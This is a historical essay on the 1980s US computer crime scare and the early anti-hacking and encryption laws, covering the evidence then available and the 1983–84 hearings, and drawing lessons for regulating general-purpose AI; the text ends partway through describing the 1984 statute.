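# What the computer crime scares of the 1980s teach about regulating general-purpose AI

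## Computers, hackers and the law before 1983

Between the late 1970s and 1990 the United States and Britain passed their first laws against breaking into computers. In the same years American officials tried to control who could obtain strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Both efforts responded to the spread of computers beyond large institutions, to the point where a teenager could buy one in a shop and connect it to the telephone line. Police, journalists and security consultants warned that people would use computers to rob banks and that strangers would get into government systems. Some of those warnings held up much better than others. Governments now have to decide what to do about general-purpose AI, again on thin evidence, and the computer scare is one of the few comparable cases old enough that we can check the predictions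 against what happened.

### Dialling in

In the 1970s a computer was usually a large machine in a bank, university or government agency, and people used it through terminals, which were keyboards with a printer or a screen. Owners connected these machines to the telephone network so that staff could work from other buildings. The connection ran through modems, which turn a computer's signals into audible tones and back. Anyone could call a machine with a modem, and a caller who entered a valid account name and password could do whatever the account holder could do. By 1980 a basic home computer cost less than $1,000, according to Gemignani's *Computer Crime* (1980), and with a modem it could serve as a terminal in any house with a telephone.

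Often a password was a computer's only protection, and it was a weak one. Users picked their own names or short words and shared them with colleagues. Manufacturers shipped machines with standard accounts whose passwords many owners never changed. Many systems did not limit the number of guesses a caller could make. Finding the right telephone number took little skill, since a home computer could dial every number in an exchange and list the ones that answered with a tone, as the teenager does in the 1983 film *WarGames*. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computer Crime* (1986), a study for Congress, concluded that in many of the teenage break-ins the intruder did little damage, or a simple safeguard would have kept him out. It suggested stricter control of passwords, or a dial-back modem, which hangs up on the caller and dials a number already on file. It also held owners who skipped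 such measures partly responsible.

"Hacker" first meant a skilled and somewhat obsessive programmer. By the early 1980s newspapers used the word for an outsider who enters a computer system without permission, and that sense stuck. Lawyers call this unauthorized access, which means entering a computer, or part of one, without the right to do so. Computer crime is a much wider term that covers any offence in which computerized data or software plays a major part, whoever commits it. For example, a payroll clerk who enters a fictitious employee commits a computer crime without hacking.

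### Keys, licences and weights

Encryption was an obvious defence for data travelling over telephone lines. A program combines the message with a key, which is a long secret number, and produces gibberish that can't be read without the right key. If the method is sound, an attacker can do no better than try every key, so the length of the key, counted in bits, determines how much work the attack takes. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. The FBI was already relying on encryption in 1982. William Bayse, who ran its technical services, told a House subcommittee that the bureau encrypted all transmissions for its sensitive investigative systems (House Judiciary Committee, *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act*, hearing record, 1984). Intelligence agencies had a reason to want encryption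 to be less common, since a cipher that protects a bank will also protect a foreign ministry.

Their main legal instrument was the export licence, the government permission needed to send a controlled item, document or program to a foreign country or person. US rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export". A licence requirement can therefore apply to research papers and teaching as well as to shipped goods.

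A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many tasks, such as drafting letters, translating or writing software, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that its makers adjust by training it on huge amounts of data. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, it can watch for abuse and cut customers off. If it publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. Nobody can then recall the copies. A model behind a company's login is a bit like a bank's computer in 1980, because its owner controls access, while an open-weight model is more like a published encryption program.

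### Overreach and lag

Under the anti-hacking laws of the 1980s, anyone could own a modem, but using it to break into a computer was an offence. Encryption controls in the same period limited the spread of the technology itself, regardless of what the recipient meant to do with it.

All of these rules, like rules for AI, can be tested for two failures, overreach and lag. A rule overreaches when it punishes or blocks conduct that does not cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Lag occurs when the rules in force do not cover a harm. A single statute can do both. Much of the argument in Washington between 1976 and 1982 was about which failure was the greater danger, at a time when nobody knew how much computer crime there was.

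### Why copying was hard to call theft

Prosecutors had no computer offence to charge, so they relied on theft, fraud and trespass. Theft was a poor fit because common law, which still shaped the statutes of many American states, defined larceny as taking and carrying away someone's personal property, intending to deprive the owner of it permanently. When someone copies a program over the telephone, the original need not move, as Gemignani pointed out, and may still be running. If only electrical signals were transmitted, a court might find that no property had changed hands. If the thief took a printout, the court might value the paper and ignore the program printed on it. Kalat recounts in *Nervous System*, a later history column, that Bill Nelson, the legislator behind Florida's computer crime law, used to complain that a thief could take a $5 million program and risk prosecution only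 for the $5 cassette tape.

Trespass law assumed that someone had entered land or interfered with goods, but a person could get into a computer by modem without leaving home. Federal fraud law was more flexible, but it applied only if the scheme used the mail or sent a signal across state lines.

Prosecutors had trouble fitting computer misuse into existing law. Susan Nycum, a lawyer who had studied computer abuse since about 1970, described several cases at the 1982 hearing. In California in 1972, a judge held that transferring a program as electronic impulses did not count as taking property under the state's trade secret law. A man called Seidlitz dialled into a former employer's computer and copied its software. A federal judge in Maryland took much the same view as the California judge and threw out a charge of receiving stolen property. Prosecutors could still charge Seidlitz with wire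 fraud, but only because two of his roughly fifty calls had crossed a state line. In Philadelphia, two programmers used $144,000 worth of their employer's computer time to run a side business rescoring sheet music. They were convicted of mail fraud because they had advertised by post. Donn Parker of the research institute SRI International, who had been collecting cases of computer abuse for over a decade, visited the pair in prison and found them bewildered. He thought the state should convict people of what they had actually done.

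Sometimes the old law gave a better answer than a new one might have. Charles Lund, a doctoral student at Virginia Polytechnic, needed the university's computer for his thesis, but his adviser had forgotten to arrange an account, so he used other people's. The computer centre put the bill at up to $26,384, and a trial court convicted him of grand larceny. An appeal court reversed the conviction because computer time could not be taken and carried away, and the printouts were worth no more than scrap paper. Four faculty members had testified that Lund would have been given an account if he had asked. Gemignani thought the outcome entirely just, but asked what would have happened if Lund had been using the computer to do other students' assignments for money, since the same reasoning would have freed him.

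The gap in the law was narrower than the cases suggest, according to the people who most wanted a new law. Parker told the 1982 hearing that every prosecutor he had questioned expected to win all the known cases under existing statutes, though many found the fit awkward. In some states, those statutes did not cover copying that stayed within the state or the use of computer time, and they probably did not cover simply getting into a computer and looking around.

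### Sixty-nine cases

The first official count came from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Computer-Related Crimes in Federal Programs* (1976) listed 69 incidents with losses of just over $2 million. Legislators who wanted a computer crime statute regularly cited the figure, although very little in the report concerned intruders or called for new law.

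People who used the systems in their ordinary jobs committed at least 50 of the 69 crimes. About 62 per cent of the cases involved false input. A clerk at a social welfare agency entered more than $90,000 in fictitious claims for accomplices, until an anonymous caller reported her. An employee who had helped to automate an accounting system invented suppliers and had the computer send them cheques, for perhaps $100,000 in all. GAO looked closely at 12 cases and traced every one to weak management controls, most often one person doing work that should have been divided between two. Its recommendations focused on separating duties and training auditors. It warned that agencies kept no separate tally of such crimes and that many more might have gone unnoticed.

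Even the minimum count included some doubtful cases. John Taber, an IBM programmer who went through the figures in 1979, reported in *On Computer Crime (Senate Bill S. 240)* that three of the Air Force's cases had not involved computers at all. He also calculated a median loss of $6,749, against an average of about $44,000. By June 1978 GAO was supporting a federal statute, and in Scantlebury (1978), *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1978 (S. 1766)*, its witness counted the 1970 bombing at the University of Wisconsin as a computer crime. The bombing killed one person and wrecked an Army mathematics centre, and a law on unauthorized access would have had no bearing on it.

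### Ribicoff's bill

Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut introduced the first federal computer crime bill in June 1977 and a nearly identical one in January 1979. The bill proposed making it an offence to put fraudulent data into a computer, use one without authorization, alter or destroy its data, or use it to steal money, services or valuable data. It covered the computers of the government, its contractors and financial institutions, as well as those of any entity "operating in or affecting interstate commerce", which in American law includes nearly every entity.

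The case for the bill rested on a gap in the theft laws and on large estimates of loss. Bequai (1980), whom Taber identified as the bill's principal author, put the annual cost of computer-related crime at more than $100 million. The surveys behind such estimates were very weak.

Taber criticized the bill by pointing to how programmers actually used computers. Its second section made intentional unauthorized use a crime carrying up to fifteen years in prison, even without fraud or damage. Programmers commonly used their employers' machines to play tic-tac-toe, balance their chequebooks and draw calendars. Some employers forbade this, some ignored it and some offered it as a perk, so the same act could be a felony in one office and allowed in another. The bill defined a computer so broadly that it covered pocket calculators. According to Taber, when someone pointed this out, Senate staff replied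 that they had meant to include them. He also noted that the Justice Department, while describing computer crime as easy to commit and hard to detect, was employing convicts at Leavenworth penitentiary to write accounting programs for the Department of Agriculture.

Some of this is a programmer defending his hobbies, and a prosecutor was very unlikely to have indicted anyone for tic-tac-toe. But the bill allowed it and left the decision to the prosecutor, which makes it an unusually clear example of overreach in a draft statute.

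The bill failed mostly because of another worry, that it would expand federal jurisdiction. At a hearing in February 1980, recorded in the Senate Subcommittee on Criminal Justice's *Computer Systems Protection Act of 1979, S 240* (1980), Colorado's attorney general asked Congress to confine the bill to computers used exclusively for federal purposes and said the states could handle the rest. The chairman of the national district attorneys' association called the bill an intrusion into local matters, though he would have welcomed technical help. The Office of Technology Assessment later named this fear as one of the chief barriers. Two successive Congresses let the proposal lapse.

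### Florida, and Nelson in Washington

Meanwhile, in 1978, Florida passed the first state computer crime law. It created one class of offences against intellectual property, meaning data and programs, and another against authorized computer users, so prosecutors no longer had to show that anyone had carried anything away. The state had recently had a real computer crime at the Flagler dog track, where an operator halted one of the machines that calculated the payoffs, moved some losing bets into the count of winners, restarted the machine and printed matching tickets. Taber, who doubted nearly everything in the files, thought this case indisputable. Nelson, who sponsored the law, later admitted that he had no statistics to justify it and had been going "a lot on blind faith".

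Four years later, Nelson was in Congress with a modified version of Ribicoff's bill, and his staff telephoned prosecutors in Florida's ten largest judicial circuits to ask how the state law was working. They found two cases under it, one in which a payroll clerk had pleaded guilty and another, still under investigation, against a disgruntled employee who had crippled a company's computer. The prosecutors liked the statute, but most had received few complaints. The prosecutor with the most cases, about a dozen in Duval County, had charged them all under the ordinary grand theft law because he feared a constitutional challenge to the new one.

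At the hearing on Nelson's bill on 23 September 1982, Roger Olsen of the Justice Department described prosecutors forcing "the square peg of computer fraud into the round hole of theft", but conceded that, with no statistics on the extent of computer crime, he could not say that legislation was clearly needed. He argued for it as a precaution, because the government might otherwise learn of the gap in the law from an enormous fraud it could not prosecute. One of his examples was a $10.2 million bank theft in Los Angeles. Kenny Hayashi, a law student who had read the transcript of the guilty plea, told the hearing that the thief had used a teletype wire transfer. In an informal survey, the FBI's field offices estimated that they had opened fewer than 100 cases involving computers in a year.

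Milton Wessel, a former prosecutor and counsel to a trade association of some 560 computer service companies, told the subcommittee that he received so few complaints of computer crime that they were at "almost the noise level". He thought managers should deal with the problem, and warned that a criminal statute would give them an excuse not to. His industry had little wish to publicise its losses, so the low number of complaints may somewhat understate the problem. His request for a proper study was harder to dismiss. Even Parker and Nycum, who favoured legislation, asked for a national commission before Congress passed any.

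Nelson himself asked where the law should draw the line, since programmers would object that they needed to play with machines to invent things. These laws would face that problem for decades. His bill tried to draw the line with a state-of-mind requirement, the rule on what an accused person must have known or intended. It referred to intent to defraud, stealing and knowingly converting property. Parker thought it fairly simple to separate malicious intruders from useful ones. Nycum was less sure, and reminded him that Seidlitz had claimed to be testing his old employer's security.

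Parker also described what he called an epidemic. Thirteen- to fifteen-year-olds and college students were using home computers and school terminals to dial into business and academic systems, and were causing "all kinds of mayhem". The chairman, Don Edwards, asked whether that would be a crime in most states. Parker said it definitely would be in California. Eighteen states had computer crime statutes by then, but he and Nycum had not yet checked whether the other statutes, or Nelson's bill, would cover it.

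## The hacking scare of 1983 and the evidence behind it

*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, nine months after Parker told Congress about an epidemic of teenage callers, and brought the idea to a mass audience. Its hero is looking for new computer games when his modem connects to the main computer at NORAD, the command that watches for a nuclear attack on North America. Thinking it is a game, he nearly starts a world war.

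The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, doubted their plot because a military computer should have been closed to public telephone lines. They asked Willis Ware, who had helped design NORAD's software and worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the Air Force. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of American cyber warfare, Ware told them that the computer was supposed to be closed, but that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. Ware had warned in a 1967 conference paper that anyone who got into one part of a shared network could reach the rest.

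### The president's question

Lasker's parents had often hosted the Reagans for dinner, and he told MEL Magazine that he telephoned Nancy Reagan's office to arrange a screening. The president watched the film at Camp David on 4 June. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about a new nuclear missile with cabinet secretaries, military advisers and sixteen members of Congress, he put down his note cards and recounted the plot. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" By Kaplan's account, Vessey returned a week later and said, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

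Vessey had passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon official responsible for command and intelligence systems. Latham had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and knew how spies broke into such systems. So the answer was most likely based on what a foreign intelligence service could do, and is weak evidence of what schoolboys could do. The answer led to a presidential directive on computer security, NSDD-145, fifteen months later.

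Kaplan published this story about three decades after the event. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was at the screening, confirmed to MEL Magazine that Reagan later raised the film with members of Congress, but he rejected the idea that films shaped the president's policy towards the Soviet Union. Computer crime was already on the agenda before the film. Nelson's bill was in its second Congress by then, and eighteen states had statutes.

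### The 414s

On 9 May 1983, more than three weeks before the film opened, an employee of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, was working from home when a user logged on as "DEMO" began sending him messages. The stranger did not seem to know what system he had reached, and wanted to know what games it had. Kalat, who tells the story, identifies him as one of a group of young computer enthusiasts in Milwaukee who called themselves the 414s. They took the name from the city's telephone code, copying local street gangs that named themselves after the numbers of the streets they controlled.

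Federal investigators were investigating seven members of the 414 gang, aged 15 to 22. Time's *The 414 Gang Strikes Again*, published in August 1983, reported that they had broken into dozens of systems, but a member writing later in CNN's *1980s teen computer hacker tells story* remembered about a dozen. They tried the standard account names and passwords printed in manufacturers' manuals. These still worked at Los Alamos because nobody had changed them when the laboratory installed the machine.

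They got into the computer at the Sloan-Kettering cancer centre in New York on 3 June with the user name "test" and the password "test". When they noticed that the system was recording their visits, they tried to delete the record and accidentally erased some of the centre's payment files. Kalat puts the damage at $1,500. The centre called the FBI, which planted a Star Trek game on the machine, waited for the hackers to come back and play it, and traced the calls to their bedrooms.

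Three years after the Sloan-Kettering break-in, the Senate Judiciary Committee described it in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), its report on the bill that became the main federal anti-hacking law. The committee wrote that the hackers had reached the radiation treatment records of 6,000 past and present patients and "had at their fingertips the ability to alter" each patient's dose, and it called such tampering potentially life-threatening. It gave no source for this. Nobody altered a dose, and the files the group destroyed were financial. Still, the committee's claim was about what an intruder could have done, and the hospital could not easily dispute it after protecting a computer with the password "test".

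### Congress watches a film clip

Members of Congress were citing *WarGames* before the public had heard of the 414s. On 14 July, a House subcommittee considered a bill by Ron Wyden of Oregon to help small firms protect their computers. According to the House Committee on Small Business' record, *Small Business Computer Crime Prevention Act* (1983), Wyden opened by remarking that anyone who had seen the film knew that infiltrating computers was no game. He said that an estimated 99 computer crimes went unnoticed for every one detected, but did not explain how the estimate was made. The chairman, Thomas Luken, put annual losses at no less than $100 million and perhaps $1 billion, and said this was probably a gross underestimate. He then said that nobody fully knew the scope of these crimes.

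Bequai, the lawyer behind Ribicoff's old bill, repeated the same range and made the same admission. The most useful witness may have been Stuart Katzke of the National Bureau of Standards, who objected to the hearing's focus on crime. He said accidents also destroy data and stop machines, and by some estimates cost more than crime did. When Luken asked which computer crime was hardest to guard against, Katzke named crimes by trusted employees with valid accounts.

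Wyden's modest bill would set up a task force to find out how large the problem was and a centre to advise small firms, but it would create no offence. Luken said he doubted that legislators were ready to define the crime.

The better-known hearing took place on 26 September, before a subcommittee chaired by Dan Glickman of Kansas. The subcommittee watched a clip from *WarGames*, then heard its first witness, Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s who had obtained immunity from prosecution. It summarized his evidence in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984). Patrick explained that the 414s traded access codes on electronic bulletin boards, computers that callers could dial to leave each other messages. At Los Alamos, the group had created an extra account so they could keep coming back, and had named it "Joshua" after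 the password in the film. They had been inside the laboratory's system before the film opened, so they presumably borrowed the name later.

Bill Nelson, a member of the full Science and Technology Committee, asked Patrick when he had first questioned the ethics of what he was doing. "Once the FBI knocked at my door," Patrick replied. He told the members that if owners changed the manufacturer's passwords, hackers would find it virtually impossible to get in without knowing the new ones, and that a computer might need more than ten years to guess a long password. He thought million-dollar security measures were unnecessary. Jimmy McClary, who ran security at Los Alamos, called the unchanged password disappointing. He also wanted people to stop treating break-ins as a game, and compared them to a joyride in a stolen car.

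The subcommittee's conclusions were much calmer than the clip. It found that the press focused on hackers, while people with authorized access remained the greatest threat to computers. It asked for a national commission and common standards for reporting computer abuse, because the lack of reliable statistics made the problem harder to understand.

### The headlines

Creative Computing (1984), a magazine for home computer users, collected some of the August headlines, including "Cancer Clinic Computer Tampered With". Patrick appeared on the cover of *Newsweek* on 5 September. The story reached New Zealand, where the newspaper article *Invasion of computers proved child's play* (1983) described a new kind of adolescent gang that had replaced the switchblade with the keyboard. The Associated Press (2015) later called the coverage a media feeding frenzy. It also called the affair the first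 hacker case the US government prosecuted, but the government had already prosecuted Seidlitz, who copied his former employer's software by telephone in the 1970s.

Time reported that hundreds of companies and computer owners were rushing to check whether anyone had tampered with their machines. Much of its evidence came from security consultants, who charged up to $1,000 a day and said they knew of at least a dozen major cases since January. The most alarming quote came from Parker, who described "a whole epidemic of malicious system hacking". A month later he told Glickman's subcommittee that there were no valid statistics on the size of the computer crime problem. Both statements could be true, but the Time article included only the first.

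### What the FBI could count

On 17 October Floyd Clarke, a deputy assistant director of the FBI, testified before Glickman's subcommittee. A draft of his testimony survives in a White House folder labelled *Computer Crime*. Clarke explained that the FBI filed its cases by the offence charged, such as wire fraud or theft of government property, and did not record whether a computer was involved. There was also no accepted definition of a computer crime. On the extent of the problem, he said that "no one knows for sure".

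As far as the FBI could tell, it had seen no dramatic increase in computer crime since the early 1970s. Clarke said an increase was logical, since there were more computers every year, but he had no credible documentation of one. He reported no significant trouble prosecuting such cases under existing laws. But he wanted Congress to settle whether entering an unprotected computer without meaning harm was trespass, and he supported two pending bills in principle.

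Clarke said that the offender in most of the bureau's cases had authorized access, but the five investigations he described all involved people without it. In 1979 a New York information company entered a Californian competitor's system and altered its records, at an estimated cost of $7.5 million. In 1980 children of middle-school age used a terminal at their New York school to get into more than 20 computers in the United States and Canada, and destroyed a Canadian firm's billing and inventory figures. A former Federal Reserve employee tried to keep reading the bank's money supply file. A man in Virginia stole the credit details of more than 80 people and used them to make purchases. The fifth case was the 414s. A listener who remembered only these examples would have been right that outsiders could do serious damage, but wrong about who usually committed computer crime.

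The Justice Department was no better informed. On 10 November John Keeney, a senior criminal lawyer there, planned to ask another subcommittee to drop the computer provisions from a credit card fraud bill for now. According to his draft, it was not clear that enough information existed about the extent and nature of computer crime for the department to form a view.

### Seventy-two losses and five answers

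Congress came to rely on a figure from a survey that a task force of the American Bar Association published in June 1984. The task force had sent questionnaires to about 1,000 organizations, including the Fortune 500 companies, banks, insurers, brokers, the main federal departments, every state attorney general and a sample of district attorneys. Only 283 replied. More than half of those said they had been victims of some form of computer crime, and 72, about a quarter, reported "known and verifiable losses" over the previous twelve months.

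The Senate Judiciary Committee put the total at between $145 million and $730 million. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) printed part of the breakdown in *Computer Crime*. Respondents had chosen a range rather than an exact amount, so the two figures seem to be the sums of the lower and upper ends of those ranges. The published counts show where the money was.

| Annual loss reported | Organizations | Lowest total | Highest total |
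|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million to $500 million | 1 | $100 million | $500 million |
| $10 million to $50 million | 4 | $40 million | $200 million |
| All smaller losses | 67 | $5 million | $30 million |
| Total | 72 | $145 million | $730 million |

Five anonymous answers therefore account for $140 million of the lower figure and $700 million of the higher one, about 96 per cent of each, and one of those answers accounts for more than two-thirds of each. The other 67 organizations lost between $5 million and $30 million combined, and 54 of the 72 put their annual loss at $100,000 or less. Taber had found the same pattern in GAO's 69 cases, where a few large losses pulled the average far above the typical loss.

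The five are hard to interpret because the survey was anonymous and nobody could follow up. The largest answer looks odd beside the list of record computer crimes that Parker gave Glickman's subcommittee, where the biggest loss between 1980 and 1982 was an inventory fraud of $67 million. Either one organization lost at least half as much again in a single year without Parker, who had 1,100 cases on file, hearing of it, or it was counting something else. A company that keeps all its accounts on a computer could describe almost any fraud as computer crime. But Parker also thought that victims hid their losses, and a hidden loss would be more likely to turn up in an anonymous survey.

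The finding that a quarter of respondents had suffered losses is also uncertain. The share among all 1,000 organizations could be as low as 7 per cent if victims were more likely to reply, or higher than a quarter if embarrassment kept them from replying. The Bar Association's task force warned against projecting its figures onto the whole country, and complained that many estimates of computer crime losses were "unexplained" and "unsupported". When the Senate Judiciary Committee used the survey to introduce its bill in 1986, it gave the range of $145 million to $730 million without that warning or any mention of the five answers. The range covered only 72 organizations, but it fell within the $100 million to $1 billion that witnesses had quoted in 1983, so it may have looked like confirmation of a national estimate.

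### Other counts

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants surveyed 5,127 banks and 1,232 insurance companies in the same period. Only 105 of the banks, 2 per cent, and 40 of the insurers, 3 per cent, said they had ever had a fraud involving data processing. Just 16 per cent of the frauds exceeded $100,000, before counting any money recovered. Clerks committed most of the small frauds, and supervisors and middle managers most of the large ones. In the banks, the most common method was diverting customers' money into the employee's own account. The accountants set out to study how such frauds worked, not how often they happened, and they asked only about fraud, so their 2 and 3 per cent and the Bar Association's 25 per cent do not measure the same thing. Even so, the gap is wide enough that anyone who quoted one figure in 1984 should have quoted the other.

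In 1983 the President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency, a body of federal inspectors, asked federal agencies for their own cases of computer fraud and abuse. They reported 172, of which 69 were fraud and 103 were abuse. The largest fraud cost $177,383. Richard Kusserow, the inspector general who led the study, told Congress that its overriding finding was that "we still do not know the scope" of the problem, because many agencies kept no systematic records.

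His office then studied 46 people who had committed such frauds. They were insiders, typically young and well regarded, and most often caseworkers, clerks or data-entry staff. Most entered false data to make the system pay out money, usually with an accomplice, and the frauds lasted about six months on average. Many were in debt or under some other strain. Nobody could say how typical the 46 were, but they closely resemble the people in GAO's files from 1976.

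The Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the Justice Department, confidentially surveyed 16 banks to try to measure electronic banking fraud. It estimated that banks nationwide lost $70 million to $100 million through cash machines in 1983, or 32 cents for every $1,000 that customers moved through them. Twelve of the banks also described 139 wire transfer frauds over five years. The average fraud put $883,279 at risk, but the bank's average loss after recoveries was $18,861, about 2 per cent of that. Reports of computer crime often gave only the amount at risk, and readers of the 1980s press could not tell how much of the money was recovered.

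A new Justice Department system for tracking fraud cases recorded 8 computer-related crimes among 3,112 cases in 1983 and 18 among 3,582 in 1984. Most involved false claims for unemployment or welfare benefits.

Specialists disagreed about whether the figures were reliable. Parker argued that none of the published ones were, including those from his own files. Robert Courtney, a security consultant, thought usable data were quite possible and offered 1,406 cases from his practice, with an average loss of $500,000. By his reckoning, only 11 per cent of the cases went to the criminal justice system and 18 per cent of those ended in a conviction, or about 28 convictions. Courtney kept his clients' details secret, so other researchers could not check his figures.

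### OTA's verdict

OTA reviewed nearly all of this evidence in 1986 and called the result an impressionistic sketch. Each survey was the first of its kind, limited in scope and seriously flawed in method. OTA was convinced that significant losses had occurred, but was not convinced that anyone knew their full extent. It had no doubt that the significance of teenage hackers had been "overblown". Victims' damage estimates also deserved some suspicion, because they sometimes included the cost of bad publicity or of security measures that the owners arguably should have bought before the break-in.

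OTA reported that nearly all computer and security experts thought break-ins from outside mattered far less than abuse by insiders. But it also noted that some hacking was becoming more harmful, that there were reports of organized crime taking an interest, and that the outside threat might grow as more computers joined telecommunications networks. It judged that the spread of small computers and networks, and greater dependence on them, had raised potential losses about tenfold.

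For theft of money, the conclusion that insiders were the main threat was well supported. GAO's cases, the accountants' survey and Kusserow's interviews all agreed, and each drew on a different source. The conclusion is weaker for intruders who only read files. Embezzlement leaves discrepancies that an auditor may find, but someone who copies a file leaves the original in place. Los Alamos noticed its intruder because he started chatting about games, and Sloan-Kettering because its billing records were missing. When Glickman asked at the hearing how an owner could tell whether someone was sabotaging a system, McClary replied that checking whether a program was still the one its author wrote was an extremely difficult and unsolved problem. A quiet, competent spy would probably not have shown up in any of the surveys. Latham knew about that danger, but the public evidence could neither confirm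 it nor rule it out.

### What the alarm got right

Much of the concern about hacking was justified, apart from the teenagers' celebrity. The 414s had very modest skills, yet they got into computers at a weapons laboratory and a hospital, which showed that systems holding sensitive records were open to anyone with a manual. Ware told Glickman's subcommittee that a machine could simply hang up after three or five wrong passwords, but that most did not. The FBI's cases show that outsiders had caused serious losses before *WarGames* came out.

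Exposure to hacking was also growing quickly. The Senate committee cited an estimate that the country had 5,000 desktop computers in 1978 and nearly 5 million in 1986. Parker put the number of home computers in 1983 at about 600,000, of which 120,000 to 180,000 had modems. It was clear even without a crime survey that more people would soon be able to do what the 414s had done.

Ware, who had helped the screenwriters, made a more careful forecast than the magazines did. In 1983 he considered the technical threat to commercial computers minimal and dishonest employees the main danger, but he expected sophisticated outside attacks to matter more once companies had dealt with dishonest staff and simple weaknesses. He warned Congress not to treat security as a question it could settle and forget, because stronger defences would bring more sophisticated attacks.

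### Was it a moral panic?

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in 1972 with a study of how the British press, police and courts reacted to seaside fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. The usual test, which he later adopted, has five criteria: concern about some conduct, hostility towards the people thought to be responsible, broad agreement that the threat is real, a reaction out of proportion to the harm, and volatility, meaning that the alarm rises and falls suddenly.

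Concern was evident in Congress, which considered at least ten measures related to computer crime in 1983 and 1984. OTA attributed part of this interest to reports about hackers. Agreement also came quickly. Many people at earlier hearings had thought the existing laws were enough, but in 1984 Congress passed its first computer crime statute without dissent. A sign of volatility is that by January 1984, Creative Computing's columnist was already joking that readers might have forgotten who Neal Patrick was.

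The hostility found in a moral panic fits the 1983 scare badly. The hero of *WarGames* is likeable, and Patrick received immunity and appeared on a magazine cover. He told The National (2025) that testifying was the most stressful part of the experience, but his answers drew laughter from the members. Parker complained in 1983 that journalists were too kind to hackers and even called them "Robin Hoods of the Information Age". Cohen's mods and rockers had no such admirers. If the public was afraid, it was probably more afraid of the telephone line into the weapons laboratory than of the boy using it.

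The reaction to teenage hackers was out of proportion to the harm they did, judging by the gap between the $1,500 of damage at Sloan-Kettering and how senators described it. It is unclear whether the reaction to computer crime in general was also disproportionate, because there was no measure of the harm it caused.

Two studies of how the laws came about partly support the "moral panic" label. Hollinger and Lanza-Kaduce (1988), in *Process of Criminalization*, reviewed the state and federal legislation and found no organized opposition and no significant involvement by interest groups. The reformers were legislators and computer crime experts rather than "moral entrepreneurs", the sociological term for people who campaign to outlaw conduct they find wicked. Some of the experts sold security advice for a living, though, so the line between expert and campaigner was not always clear. Hollinger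 and Lanza-Kaduce also found that the media were crucial, both as a source of data on how common the offences were and in shaping the response, which fits Cohen's account of moral panics.

Michalowski and Pfuhl (1991), in *Technology, Property, and Law*, argued instead that legislators passed computer crime laws because they needed to fit a new form of value, computerized information, into property law, and wanted to protect established relations of power and knowledge that computers had disturbed. They counted 48 states that passed such laws between 1975 and 1986, 30 of them between 1982 and 1985, and found no corresponding wave of prosecutions.

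The dates suggest that the scare sped up a process already under way. Clarke's draft put the number of states with computer crime laws at 21 in October 1983, and OTA counted 45 by late 1985, though three of those had made only a small change to their definition of property. So about half the states acted in the two years after the 414s became famous. The property explanation does not easily explain that timing, since information was just as valuable in 1981. The panic explanation cannot account for the earlier laws, including Florida's, which was more a response to the dog track case than to hackers.

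Nycum and Parker telephoned 106 police officers and prosecutors in states with computer crime statutes, and in early 1985 reported 67 investigations under those statutes, leading to 56 indictments and 32 convictions. Many of the prosecutors did not know that their state had such a law. Low use of the new laws is limited evidence of panic, because prosecutors could still charge theft or fraud, and often preferred to when those charges carried heavier penalties.

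## The United States anti-hacking statutes of 1984 and 1986

While the states were passing their own laws, members of Congress were arguing over what the federal crime should be. OTA's *Computer Crime* sorted their bills into two kinds. Some treated the offence as a trespass, committed by getting into a computer, or into certain kinds of information, without permission. Others treated the computer as a tool, like the post in a mail fraud, and the crime was whatever the offender used it to do. The choice affected what a prosecutor had to prove. Lack of permission is fairly easy to prove when a stranger dials in from another city, but much harder when a clerk with a valid account enters a false claim.

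### Rival bills

William Hughes of New Jersey, who chaired the House Subcommittee on Crime, wrote a trespass bill. Nelson's bill, which had 118 co-sponsors by March 1984, concentrated on fraud and damage. The Justice Department was drafting a third bill for the Reagan administration. The draft is in the Reagan Library's *Computer Crime (2 of 2)*, a folder from the files of John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later Chief Justice.

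The draft is dated 10 November 1983, the day Keeney was due to tell Congress that the department might not know enough about computer crime to form a view. By March 1984 Robert McConnell, who handled the department's relations with Congress, was urging the White House to clear the bill quickly. He cited press attention, growing congressional interest and the danger that the administration would be "left behind", but no new figures on computer crime. The covering letter drafted for the Speaker of the House called computer crime "a growing problem", although the FBI had told Congress five months earlier that it could not document an increase.

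The department wanted to make computer fraud a felony, in wording copied from the mail and wire fraud statutes so that courts could apply existing case law. It also wanted to make it a felony to damage a computer or its data, and a misdemeanour to enter a government or bank computer without authorization, even if the intruder took nothing. The drafters compared unauthorized entry to slipping into someone's house to read their private papers. Anyone convicted would also forfeit the computer they had used. The drafters reasoned that judges would rarely imprison a teenager for looking around, but that he might fear losing an expensive machine. Roberts joked to his superior that this penalty was meant for "junior high school computer whizzes" who broke into Los Alamos and re-aimed the country's nuclear missiles at New Jersey, Hughes's state.

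The fraud and damage offences in this draft covered any computer that used "a facility of interstate commerce", such as a telephone line on an interstate call. The drafters acknowledged that this would bring a very large number of computers under federal jurisdiction. Keeney (1985) conceded the following year, in *Statement of John C. Keeney*, that the administration had sent its bill to Congress too late for members to consider it in depth.

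### What Congress passed in 1984

The House passed Hughes's bill in July 1984. Parts of it became law on 12 October, attached to a spending measure along with hundreds of pages of other crime legislation. The enacted parts created three offences.

Knowingly getting into a computer without authorization and obtaining classified information became a felony punishable by up to ten years in prison. The crime also required that the offender intend, or have reason to believe, that someone would use the information to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

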